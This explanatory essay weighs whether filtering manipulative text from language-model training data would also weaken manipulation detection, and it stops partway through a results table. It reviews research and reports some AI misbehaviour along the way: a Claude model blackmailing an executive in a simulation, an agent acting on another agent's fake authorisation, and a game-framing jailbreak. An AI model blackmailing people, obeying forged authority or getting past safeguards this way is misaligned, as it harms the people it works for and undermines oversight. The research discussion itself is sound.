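# Would removing manipulative text from AI training data also remove the ability to detect manipulation?

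## Detecting and performing deception: the abilities and the dispute

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous collection of text. That text includes examples of people deceiving and manipulating one another, as well as explanations of how the tricks work. Several writers want AI companies to remove such text before training to make the models less manipulative. Others reply that a model needs the same text to recognize attempts to trick it or its user.

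Suppose an accounts clerk gets an email at 4:40 on a Friday afternoon, apparently from the company's finance director. The sender writes that a supplier will withdraw from a contract unless the attached invoice is paid by five. The sender claims to be about to enter a board meeting and unable to take calls. The deal is supposedly confidential, so the clerk should tell nobody about it until Monday.

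None of this is true, but whoever wrote it understood the clerk rather well. The clerk does not know where the director is this afternoon, wants the director's good opinion, and fears being blamed for a lost contract more than for an odd payment. Given an hour, the clerk would phone somebody. The deadline leaves no time for that, the supposed board meeting makes the director seem unreachable, and the request for confidentiality discourages the clerk from asking the colleague at the next desk.

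A defender has to run the same reasoning backwards, asking why a director with a real invoice would block every way of confirming it, and who gains if the clerk hurries. The defender and the fraudster need much of the same knowledge, but only the fraudster has to imitate the director's tone of voice and name a plausible supplier. The defender can also use facts that have nothing to do with minds, such as the company's rule on second signatures or the odd domain in the sender's address. A clerk who always rings back on a known number will stop this fraud without any insight into the person behind it.

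AI systems now both send and receive this sort of message. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Martin Skladany quotes a blackmail note that a Claude model wrote in a controlled simulation by its maker, Anthropic. The note gave an executive seven minutes to decide. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) recounts an episode from a security test in July 2026. An OpenAI agent (a model that acts through software tools as well as answering questions) had reasoned that it should do no unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board, with an invented six-minute deadline. The first agent took the post as authorisation and ran the code.

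### The terms

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, and to use this to predict or explain their behaviour. Psychologists usually test for it with a story, described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026). A character puts an object in one place and leaves the room, and someone else moves the object. Psychologists then ask a child where the character will look for it on returning. A child who names the original place understands that people act on false beliefs. Deceivers need this understanding because they are trying to create a false belief in someone else.

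*Persuasion* means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication, by fair or unfair means. A doctor who presents the evidence for a vaccine is persuading, and so is the person who wrote the email.

*Manipulation* is narrower. It is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning, whether or not the manipulator says anything false. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion and from coercion, but beyond that they disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of the definitions into rough families, which treat manipulation as a way around reason, as trickery or as pressure. This disagreement will matter to anyone who has to label text. Most of the encyclopedia's examples, which include guilt trips, nagging and playing up something the target already fears, don't require a lie.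 If the invoice had been real, and the director had held it back until Friday afternoon so that the clerk would be too rushed to query it, the director would have manipulated the clerk without saying anything false.

*Deception* is intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. This definition is hard to apply to language models because people dispute whether they intend anything. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a functional definition that leaves out intention. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief at odds with the sender's own, acts reasonably on it, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. Hallucination, in which a model makes things up, doesn't count because the model gains nothing from the listener's reaction. The functional definition gives experimenters something to observe without settling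 what goes on inside the model.

*Vigilance* is judging which information to use and which to discard, including noticing and resisting attempts to mislead. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms for it, and that communication might not be worth the risk without them. An informant has to be both competent and benevolent, so vigilance covers honest mistakes as well as lies. Vigilance against lies requires the listener to recognize that the speaker believes a claim is false but wants the listener to believe it is true. People can be vigilant without being generally suspicious. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide largely because everyone pays some attention to everyone else. Someone who rejected every claim would avoid being deceived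 but would also discard useful information. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) applies the same standard to AI agents, counting an agent as more vigilant only if it gets better at telling good claims from bad, not if it merely gives way less often.

*Production* means performing deception or manipulation, and *detection* means recognising it when others do it. Either can be a matter of *capability*, what a model is able to do, or of *propensity*, what it tends to do. A model might be able to write the clerk's email but decline whenever anyone asks. It might also be able to recognise that the email is deceptive but pay the invoice anyway, because nothing prompted it to check. People who want less manipulative AI mostly care about what models tend to produce. Removing text from training is a less precise way to change that, because it targets what models are able to produce, and the worry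 is that it also weakens detection.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, draws the same distinction between capability and propensity. It divides human cognition into ten faculties against which to measure AI systems. One is social cognition, which covers social perception, theory of mind and social skills. The paper lists four social skills: cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. It notes that deception and persuasion could each count as harmful "depending on the context", but otherwise treats them, like cooperation, as ordinary parts of dealing with people. Detecting deception has no entry of its own, so an evaluator who worked through the list would test whether a model can mislead, but would have to look for the ability to detect lies somewhere under theory of mind or social perception.

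### How a model gets its skills, and what a filter takes out

In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next *token* in a stretch of text, an enormous number of times. A token is a word or a piece of one. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of a common scheme that cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. At a probability of 10% the penalty is about 2.3, and at 50% it is about 0.7. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, without anyone telling the model what a lie or a clerk is.

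Learning to predict text gives a model skills because those skills lower its penalty for wrong predictions. Suppose a news story about the Friday fraud reaches the words "the clerk rang the director, who said he had never". A model that keeps track of what the director knows and the clerk does not will put more probability on "sent". To predict the next line of the fraudulent email itself, posted in a security archive, a model has to anticipate what a fraudster would write. A model that can predict the line can also write it, because it writes by predicting text and feeding its own guesses back in. To predict a leaflet for bank staff that begins "signs of a fraudulent request include", a model has to name the signs. The email is a *demonstration*, text in which someone carries out manipulation in their own words, and the leaflet is a *description*, text that reports, explains or warns about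 manipulation. Many documents are both, such as a leaflet that reprints the email.

Some critics doubt that an exercise this simple can produce anything like an understanding of other minds. Keller and Eisenmann reply that evolution basically selects for survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that hold territories and form social bonds. There is still dispute over how closely a model's theory of mind resembles a person's.

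A freshly pretrained model only continues text, whether that text is the fraudster's email or the bank's leaflet. Developers then use *post-training* to shape it into an assistant or agent. They train it on examples of instructions with suitable responses. Human raters compare its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers also train many recent models to work through a problem in writing before answering. During post-training, a model also learns to refuse when someone asks it for the clerk's email.

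That refusal may be shallow. Casper (2023), in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, argues that this kind of training corrects a model's outward behaviour but leaves most of its knowledge intact. This would explain why users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that bring back what the developers had trained away. Post-training can also encourage deception. Dearnaley (2023), in *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, points out that pretraining gives immediate, detailed feedback on every token, whereas later training on rewards could settle on a strategy of pretending to be honest, if the pretence scores well. So a model might learn what it needs for deceit from text but acquire the habit from its rewards, in which case filtering the text would not address the habit.

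Before all of this, a *filter* removes documents from the training data. The filter is a rule or a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories, often itself a small model), and it removes a document when the document's score passes a threshold. Suppose 10,000 of a million documents are manipulative. The classifier scores each document from 0 to 1, and the developer deletes everything above 0.5. Suppose this deletes 20,000 documents, of which 9,000 are manipulative. The filter's *recall*, the share of the manipulative documents that it caught, is 90%. Its *precision*, the share of its deletions that were correct, is only 45%. The other 11,000 deletions are *false positives*. They are only about 1% of the harmless documents, but they outnumber the correct deletions because harmless documents are so much more common.

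If the developer raised the threshold to 0.9, the filter might delete 6,000 documents, 5,400 of them manipulative. Precision would rise to 90%, recall would fall to 54%, and 4,600 manipulative documents would go into training.

The harmless documents wrongly flagged would presumably be the ones that resemble manipulation, such as fraud warnings, court reports and novels about swindlers. A model could learn from those documents how to protect someone from manipulation. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* raises the general problem that a filter thorough enough to stop a big model from guessing the forbidden content may also damage its performance on related tasks.

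Skladany would instead cut by subject. He wants lawmakers to ban research in behavioural economics and neuroscience from training data, including work on framing effects, loss aversion (people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain) and how time pressure affects decisions. His ban would deliberately remove a paper explaining why the clerk's deadline works, which a filter aimed at manipulative messages would remove only by mistake.

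### The argument

The objection to filtering, in its simplest form, goes like this:

1. Detecting manipulation and producing it draw on the same knowledge.
2. A language model gets that knowledge from the same text.
3. Filtering out that text therefore removes both abilities.

The clerk's email and some research on children make the claim of shared knowledge attractive. According to Sperber and colleagues, at around four children become much more selective in whom they trust and much more able to manipulate what others believe. But they also trace vigilance to several mechanisms that develop separately, including mindreading, a moral sense and a grasp of how people come to know things. If that is right, detecting and performing deception are overlapping but distinct abilities, and a filter might hurt one more than the other.

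Chen and colleagues hold a much stronger view, that deception and advanced reasoning are too entangled for anyone to remove one without damaging the other. The objection does not depend on a claim this strong. Their claim also concerns capability. By their own account, deceptive behaviour requires an incentive and a trigger as well, so a model could keep the capability and have no occasion to use it.

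The claim about text assumes that a model can learn about manipulation only from manipulative text. Novels, advice columns and histories of diplomacy also teach what people want and where their judgement goes wrong. If a model can piece the knowledge together from those, the objection that filtering removes the ability to detect manipulation fails, but filtering also leaves the ability to manipulate in place. Skladany concedes that an AI might work out human weaknesses from the way people communicate, but thinks companies should filter anyway.

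People who want to filter out manipulative text but keep a model's ability to detect manipulation therefore need that text to matter a good deal for producing manipulation and much less for detecting it. Hardly anyone has trained a model without deceptive text and then measured both abilities, so much of the evidence comes by analogy from experiments that filtered out toxic language or medical material.

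Some would exclude manipulative writing, or the science of human weaknesses, from training. Skladany would make exceptions for specialised medical and educational tools, and Casper holds more generally that a model in a high-stakes setting should know only what its task requires. Others would keep the text, arguing that a model trained only on harmless text cannot defend itself. MiguelDev, a commenter under Casper's post, compares such a model to a rabbit among predators. A third group would keep descriptions of manipulation but remove or label demonstrations of it, so that the model learns what manipulation looks like without learning to imitate it.

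## The case for leaving manipulative text out of training

Skladany proposes "datarails" to complement the guardrails that limit what a chatbot will write. Lawmakers would draw up a list of information that companies may not put into training sets. Under behavioural economics, he lists loss aversion, framing effects (people choose differently when the same options are worded differently), anchoring (a first number pulls later guesses towards it), present bias, herd behaviour, choice overload and the endowment effect (people overvalue what they already own). Under neuroscience, he would exclude work on how regions of the brain interact and on how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions. He expects the list to grow, and suggests research on child development as a fairly uncontroversial addition.

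Existing law doesn't require companies to leave manipulative text out of training data. The European Union's AI Act bans some outputs, such as subliminal messages, and a Colorado privacy law requires consent before a company uses data from a person's brain. Neither law stops a company from training a model on published research into how to exploit people in general.

Skladany wants to police training data because he thinks companies will keep failing to police outputs. A developer who relies on guardrails has to foresee every trick that users might try. He cites a hacker who got bomb-making instructions from ChatGPT by telling it that he wanted to "play a game" and setting up a fictional scenario in which the rules didn't apply. Some harmful output is also hard to spot, because a chatbot could include occasional falsehoods in mostly accurate answers, none of which would look alarming alone.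 A training set doesn't change while the company checks it. Social media companies have to catch forbidden videos as hundreds of millions of people upload them, whereas an AI company only has to clean a collection that it put together itself.

He adds that Chinese censors have managed to scrub discussion of Tiananmen Square from the internet their citizens see. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Tiananmen Square is a named place and event, while loss aversion turns up in every sales pitch that warns customers not to miss out, usually without its name. The survey *AI Deception* also gives a much less optimistic account of cost, describing the curation of pretraining data as often too expensive at scale. Deleting the archive of an economics journal would be cheap, but finding every marketing course, self-help book and blog post that explains the same findings would be expensive.

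To enforce the ban, Skladany would make companies verify that they had left the material out, document how they did it, and disclose a random sample of their training data. Governments would try to jailbreak models into producing the banned content and would offer bounties to outside hackers who succeeded. He also wants an international treaty, though he thinks foreign companies would probably follow an American rule anyway to keep access to American customers.

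The random sample would catch only large violations. If one document in 100,000 were banned material, an inspector who read 10,000 documents would have about a 90% chance of finding none of it. In the jailbreak test, a model that explained loss aversion might have worked it out from ordinary conversation, so its answer wouldn't prove that its maker had broken the law.

Under his exceptions, medical and public-health systems could use the research only in specific contexts, and educational tools would need a firewall separating them from other AI programs, the internet and other training data.

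The ban would remove knowledge of human weaknesses, such as the papers on time pressure, but keep examples of manipulation, including every archived copy of the Friday email. In the terms of the previous section, it would mostly delete descriptions and keep demonstrations. This looks like a poor choice for a company that wants its model to protect people, since the papers could help a model explain the trick to the clerk and the emails could help it write another one. Skladany would presumably answer that he fears manipulation subtler than anything in today's scams, which a model with only old scams to copy might never produce. But his opening example is the blackmail note with the seven-minute deadline, and a model doesn't need behavioural economics to write one because thrillers are full of them.

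### Knowing only what the job requires

Casper bases his argument for exclusion on his view that post-training is shallow, and his 2023 essay collects evidence that it is easy to reverse. Researchers had undone the safety training of leading models by training them on as few as ten more examples, and in some cases on examples that contained nothing harmful. Others had recovered abilities that a model had stopped displaying after later training. Casper compares post-training to a thin wrapper around machinery that pretraining built.

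Casper mainly wants protection against failures that nobody has thought of, which developers can't train against. Suppose a model has learned to write emails that frighten clerks into paying, and post-training has taught it to refuse when a user asks for one. Nobody can list in advance all the situations in which the model might use that skill without being asked. A model that never learned the skill should be safer in all of them.

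Casper describes two ways to do this. A developer can limit a model to what it needs, as with a whitelist, or remove particular abilities, as with a blacklist. The simplest form of whitelisting is to train a model from scratch on carefully chosen text. He considers this powerful and probably underrated, though he expects developers to also need tools that work directly on the network. He lists human psychology among the subjects that some high-stakes models might not need, and gives dishonesty and manipulation as examples of tendencies worth removing.

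What Casper's rule removes depends on the model's job. The rule would take knowledge of why deadlines rattle people away from a model that writes thermostat software, which doesn't need it, but would leave it in a model that pays invoices, which will eventually receive the Friday email. The rule gives little guidance for a general assistant, which may have to do both jobs. Casper accepts that many systems need broad abilities and says he isn't arguing for narrow AI only.

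Casper's standard for a successful removal is demanding, which is a problem for anyone who also wants the model to detect manipulation. His running example is knowledge that would help a bioterrorist. He would take it as a bad sign if someone could train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell whether a described procedure would produce a working weapon. By this standard, the model should lose the ability to judge such procedures as well as the ability to write them. He doesn't apply the test to manipulation. If he did, a model would pass only when nothing inside it distinguished a message likely to fool the clerk from one that wouldn't, and such a model would be bad at detecting manipulation. Casper also asks that removal leave wanted abilities intact. A developer may be able to meet both demands for bioweapons, because few users need a model that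 can assess recipes for pathogens, but many would want one that can recognise a fraud.

### Text about AI that misbehaves

Skladany and Casper both want to limit a model's capabilities. In 2025, Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a different worry about models' tendencies, which he called *self-fulfilling misalignment*. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users don't want, and the internet has a lot of writing about such AIs, from science fiction to technical papers on how a model might deceive its developers. Turner hypothesized that training a model to predict this writing makes it more likely to behave like the AIs described.

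During pretraining, the model picks up general statements about how AIs behave. When its developer later tells it that it is an AI assistant, it predicts what one would do next. If most of the AIs in its training text lie to avoid being switched off, lying becomes a more probable continuation. Turner accepts that a capable model will learn that deception exists, but he worries that text which repeatedly pairs "AI" with "deceives" will make the model more likely to deceive. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he says the hypothesis is still "pretty hypothetical".

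This argument concerns text about machines. It applies only by analogy to text in which people manipulate people, and the analogy is imperfect, because a system told that it is an AI has more reason to imitate HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, than to imitate a human con artist.

The blackmail simulation that Skladany describes has become the main real-life evidence put forward for this case. In some versions of the test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail as much as 96% of the time. In *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's researchers considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had merely failed to remove it from the pretrained model. They ran a scaled-down version of post-training on a smaller model, and the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly before levelling off. They concluded that the behaviour came largely from the pretrained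 model. The Next Web (2026) quotes them as tracing it to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

The second claim goes further than the experiment. *Hyperstition* is the idea that writing about a thing helps to bring it about, and the essay *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* argues that Anthropic's results fit other explanations equally well. The model may have learned from the many stories in which one person blackmails another, and taken the role of the disgruntled employee. The scenario was also contrived, with the affair and the planned shutdown obviously staged. Or later training on rewards may have given the model a weak drive towards power. The first explanation would support the wider case for exclusion. If the model learned blackmail from stories about people, filtering out human manipulation might remove the source, while filtering out evil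 robots would not.

Anthropic fixed the problem by adding training data rather than filtering it. Its researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character the company wants Claude to have, together with fictional stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. With further changes to training, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test.

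### The Alignment Pretraining study

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested Turner's hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining several models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text. A full run cost about $35,000.

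The researchers used a blocklist to filter the training data for one model. The list deleted any document containing certain terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models". It also deleted documents that combined certain words, such as "robot" with "manipulates" or "dangerous". The researchers tuned the list on 529 hand-labelled documents. They wanted it to catch all 230 that dealt with misaligned AI, or with other non-human minds in conflict with people, while deleting less than a tenth of the training data. The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the later material. The researchers replaced the deleted text with repeats of documents that had passed the filter, so both models trained on the same amount of text.

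Filtering with a list like this removes much more than stories about evil machines. For example, it removed a news report about a public discussion at Carnegie Mellon University on the ethics of military AI. The model trained on the filtered data therefore saw very little about AI, good or bad. As a result, the experiment doesn't show whether the bad portrayals caused the damage.

Two other models were trained on the unfiltered text plus extra documents written by other language models. These documents made up about 1% of each model's training. One model's documents showed AIs choosing badly in high-stakes situations, while the other's showed AIs choosing well and explained why.

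To compare the models, the researchers used 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from AI safety texts. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model has to design its own successor, and can either give it the goals in the official specification or make it loyal to the model's own values while misleading the evaluators. Other questions concern flattery, power-seeking and deliberate underperformance on tests. The researchers averaged each model's answers over eight versions of the prompt, which varied the wording and swapped the order of the options.

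The extra documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, blog posts and podcasts. A model could do well on these questions just because it had seen something close to the answer. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives results after post-training, with an added instruction in the prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

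| Text about AI in the training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, good examples added | 4% | 4% | 7% |

The best direct evidence for the exclusion view is that removing a class of text lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 percentage points on one set of questions and by 18 on the other. Filtering also reduced general ability only slightly. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven standard benchmarks in areas such as knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model. But none of the seven benchmarks tested the ability to detect manipulation.

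Adding good examples worked much better than filtering and required no deletions. The drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is more convincing than the drop from 45% to 9%, because the training data contained no documents written for the textbook questions. Combining filtering with good examples improved the results by only a few more points.

The test measures only a narrow part of a model's propensity to act dishonestly. The model chooses between two prewritten actions, and in the successor question the dishonest option explicitly mentions misleading the evaluators. The model doesn't have to think up a deception, keep it going through a conversation or carry it out with real tools. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that models of this size couldn't manage more realistic tests. The test also doesn't measure detection, because the model never has to judge whether somebody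 else is lying. A model could choose the honest action all 4,174 times and still be deceived into paying the Friday invoice.

In a second test, the researchers gave the pretrained models a questionnaire on the "Dark Triad" of personality traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). Here, however, the filtered model did worse than the unfiltered one. The researchers think it had learned so little about how an AI system should behave that its answers were closer to random. Post-training later removed most of these differences.

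### What survived post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training on about 2.15 million example conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. On the article questions, filtering's advantage shrank from 14 points to between 4 and 10, depending on what the prompt told the model about itself. The model with good examples kept a much larger lead.

The result for the model with added bad examples is harder to explain. It was the worst of the group before post-training, but afterwards it made fewer bad choices than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to find and correct. But when the researchers added bad examples only in the last tenth of training or later, the post-trained models chose the misaligned action 42% to 43% of the time under the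 same prompt, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The researchers didn't have the resources to repeat each training run with a different random starting point, so some of the smaller gaps in the table may be luck, though the gap between filtering and adding good examples is probably too large to be.

They also checked whether the effects would last through further training. Training on code and multiple-choice questions left the models' scores roughly unchanged, but training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips made all four main models misaligned well beyond the subject of the advice. The filtered model was no better protected than the others, which suggests that a habit left out of pretraining may not stay out. However, this isn't a fair test of Casper's proposal, because the blocklist removed writing about AI and left in nearly all the writing about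 human wrongdoing.

### Whether to filter anyway

Some critics of Turner's hypothesis would still accept a limited filter. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* weakly favours removing psychotic fictional AIs such as Skynet, which tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. It would keep serious arguments about why a capable AI might seek power, partly because a model could learn the same lesson from the history of the Spanish conquests. *Against misalignment as self fulfilling*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers the effect of any one story negligible. If later experiments proved the danger serious, the group would want companies to clean their data, not people to stop writing about misaligned AI.

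Tice and colleagues are less enthusiastic about filtering than their results might suggest. They don't think the small extra gain justifies the work or the risk of losing useful text when a developer is already adding good examples. Many of their good examples show an AI considering the misaligned action and then rejecting it. The filtered model had been trained on very few examples of an AI facing such a choice, and they suspect that this is why it did worse. They would still consider filtering narrow, dangerous material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model detect when it is being monitored. They cite an earlier project, Deep Ignorance, as evidence that careful filtering can prevent a model from learning a chosen technical subject.

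O'Brien, one of the co-authors, later described the benefit of filtering as modest and said the team had deliberately not made it a central recommendation. Another author told a reader that they did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI at all. Their main concern was that a filtered model would understand AI risks much less well, making it less useful to researchers who want AI to help with safety work and a worse adviser to policymakers and the public. The study didn't measure this predicted loss.

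## The case for keeping manipulative text in training

Other researchers have measured the kind of loss that Tice and colleagues only predicted, but they studied toxic language, such as insults, threats, obscenities and attacks on minorities. Their results are the best evidence for keeping manipulative text in training, although none of their experiments involved manipulation.

Toxic text is a fair analogue for manipulative text in some respects. Developers filter it out because they expect a model to imitate it, which is also the worry about the Friday email. But they also want models that recognise it, because online platforms need help moderating comments. Toxicity therefore raises the same conflict between production and detection, and researchers can measure both with little effort. The main weakness of the analogy is that the wording usually reveals an insult but often doesn't reveal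 a lie.

### Why a model might need to see manipulation

Filtering changes what a model trains on but not what people later send it. Even if a developer deletes every fraudulent invoice request from the training data, the model will still receive the Friday email once it starts paying invoices. If all the urgent requests left in its training text came from real directors with real suppliers, the model would have learned that such requests are genuine and that directors who say they are in a meeting are telling the truth. It might be able to define "fraud" and still have no basis for flagging this email. A model also trained on thousands of scams can learn that deadlines, secrecy and unreachable bosses tend to appear together in fraud.

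A model may also need to detect problems in its own writing. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, point out that people often say toxic things by accident because they don't know all the ways a remark can offend. They suggest that a model that understands toxicity better might be more aware of producing it. Similarly, a model writing a charity appeal could play on the reader's guilt without recognising this as manipulation.

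MiguelDev's comparison of an innocent model to a rabbit among predators illustrates the worry, but it doesn't justify keeping every kind of manipulative text, because a rabbit can recognise a fox without knowing how to hunt. Exposure to such text also doesn't guarantee that a model will detect manipulation. The training text of the OpenAI agent that was fooled by another agent's "GO" presumably included many false claims of authority.

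### What filtering did to the detection of toxic language

The finding that filtering harms detection comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023). They pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, to test how the age, source and content of training text affect a model. For the toxicity experiments, they used the Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments, to score each document from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). They then trained separate models after removing all documents that scored above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They trained one more model with an *inverse filter*, which removed the least toxic documents instead.

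To test detection, the researchers trained each model further on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, then measured how well it told new examples apart. To test production, they had each model continue a set of prompts many times and used the Perspective API to flag toxic continuations. They also tested the models on question-answering tasks unrelated to toxicity. The table shows the results for models trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, as percentage changes from the unfiltered model.

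| Documents removed | Data kept | Identifying toxicity | Generating toxicity | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
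| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |

Stricter filters lowered models' ability both to produce toxic text and to detect it, as the objection to filtering predicts. But the strictest filter reduced production about ten times as much as detection. If manipulation behaved like toxicity, a developer could halve a model's manipulative output while lowering its detection score by about 5%, and Skladany would probably accept that tradeoff.

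The average understates the loss on the hardest test. The detection score is the chance that a model rates a random toxic example as more toxic than a random harmless one. On ToxiGen, a collection of mostly subtle hostility towards minorities, the strictest filter lowered this chance only from 91.1% to 90.2%. On the last round of DynaHate, whose creators designed the examples to fool classifiers, it fell from 84.2% to 75.6%, so the model ranked 24% of pairs in the wrong order instead of 16%. Fraudsters also adapt their messages to get past detectors, so DynaHate is probably the better guide to how well a filtered model would detect those messages.

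Some of the damage might come from having less text to learn from, since the strictest filter deleted 39% of the documents. Longpre and colleagues raise this possibility for the loss in question answering. But it can't fully explain the damage to detection. A *quality filter*, which kept documents that resembled Wikipedia and books, removed 54% of C4 at its strictest, yet it improved detection by 1.8%, slightly more than the inverse filter did. The model trained on the remaining text also generated 9.6% more toxic text.

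Books may be part of the reason. In the Pile, a second collection the researchers used, books scored just below Wikipedia on the quality filter but contained the most profanity and sexual content. When the researchers removed books, about 7% of the Pile, detection fell by 1.3% and toxic generation by 6.2%. Removing chat logs, subtitles and other social text, about 1% of the Pile, made almost no difference. The comparison is rough because the amounts differ, but it suggests that a model can learn about abuse from edited prose as well as from abusive comments. A filter for manipulation would face the same problem with novels, which contain many liars and also show how other characters find them out.

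The inverse filter gave the best detection of any toxicity filter on all four test sets. Longpre and colleagues recommend it to anyone building a model for work with toxic text, and advise developers more generally to preserve detection during pretraining and reduce toxic output by other means. But the inverse filter's benefit is uncertain. The researchers trained each model only once, and their two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 differ by 1.9 points on one test. The inverse filter's largest gain was 2 points, on that same test. The loss of almost 9 points on DynaHate is much harder to attribute to chance.

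The results of the extra training on labelled examples can support either side. A developer who filtered the pretraining data could teach detection afterwards, and in this experiment that recovered most of the ability, but the gap on DynaHate remained after 10,000 steps of training on labelled hate speech. Filtering did better in Rathi and Radford's experiments with medical text.

### Adding toxic text to make a model less toxic

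Longpre and colleagues' advice works only if developers can suppress toxic output later. Li and colleagues tested whether toxic training text makes this easier. Like Casper, they think post-training is shallow, but they draw the opposite conclusion about pretraining. They would include toxic text in pretraining so that the model forms a more distinct concept of toxicity, which developers can then find and weaken.

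Their explanation starts with how a network stores concepts. As a model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept, or *feature*, often corresponds to a direction in that space. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with an imaginary AI that has three neurons. If the concept of cats produces average activations of 0.8, 0 and 0.35, the cat direction runs from zero to that point. A simple probe measures how far new activations lie along that direction. Researchers can also push activations along it to strengthen the concept of cats in the model.

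Pushing along one direction can have side effects if other concepts lie close to it. Li and colleagues therefore define the *entanglement* of a feature as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's direction:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over every j other than i

Here v(i) is the direction of feature i, scaled to length one. The score is 0 if a feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. Opposite directions also count as entangled, because strengthening one concept then weakens the other.

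A network with more features than dimensions can't keep them all at right angles, a situation known as *superposition*. With N features in M dimensions, the highest entanglement in the set can't be lower than:

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

Three features spread as evenly as possible in a plane each score 0.5. The network could place one at right angles to the other two, giving it a score of 0, but the other two would then have to share a line. Making one concept clearer can therefore make its neighbours less clear.

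To see which concepts get clear directions, Li and colleagues trained a tiny network with 4 dimensions on sequences from three artificial sources. Each source supplied 4 distinct sequences, for a total of 12 features. The formula gives a minimum entanglement of √(8/44), or about 0.43. They then made one source rarer than the others and trained the network ten times on each mixture. Features from the common sources had an average entanglement of about 0.8, well above the minimum. Features from the rare source were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards that average as the researchers added more data from that source. Li and colleagues inferred that a model trained on clean text might entangle toxicity with other concepts because its training data contains so little toxic text.

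They tested this on Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained one version only on C4, which they treated as clean text. For the others, they kept the same amount of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, in steps of 5% up to 25%. They trained each version twice.

Detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose. These models had only four worked examples in the prompt to learn from, so this result doesn't depend on the extra training that Longpre and colleagues used. General knowledge hardly changed. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at a share of 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%.

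The researchers also trained probes to tell toxic ToxiGen examples from harmless ones, one for each of the model's attention heads (the parts that pass information between words). Average probe accuracy was roughly one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text, a small but statistically significant difference. This model also had more heads with unusually accurate probes, which matters more for the next step.

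That next step was *steering*, in which the researchers pushed the activations of the model's 30 most useful heads away from toxicity while it wrote. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. It shows toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, and the loss, which is the average penalty for wrong predictions on ordinary web text.

| Training text and steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
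|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41 | 31 | 2.60 |
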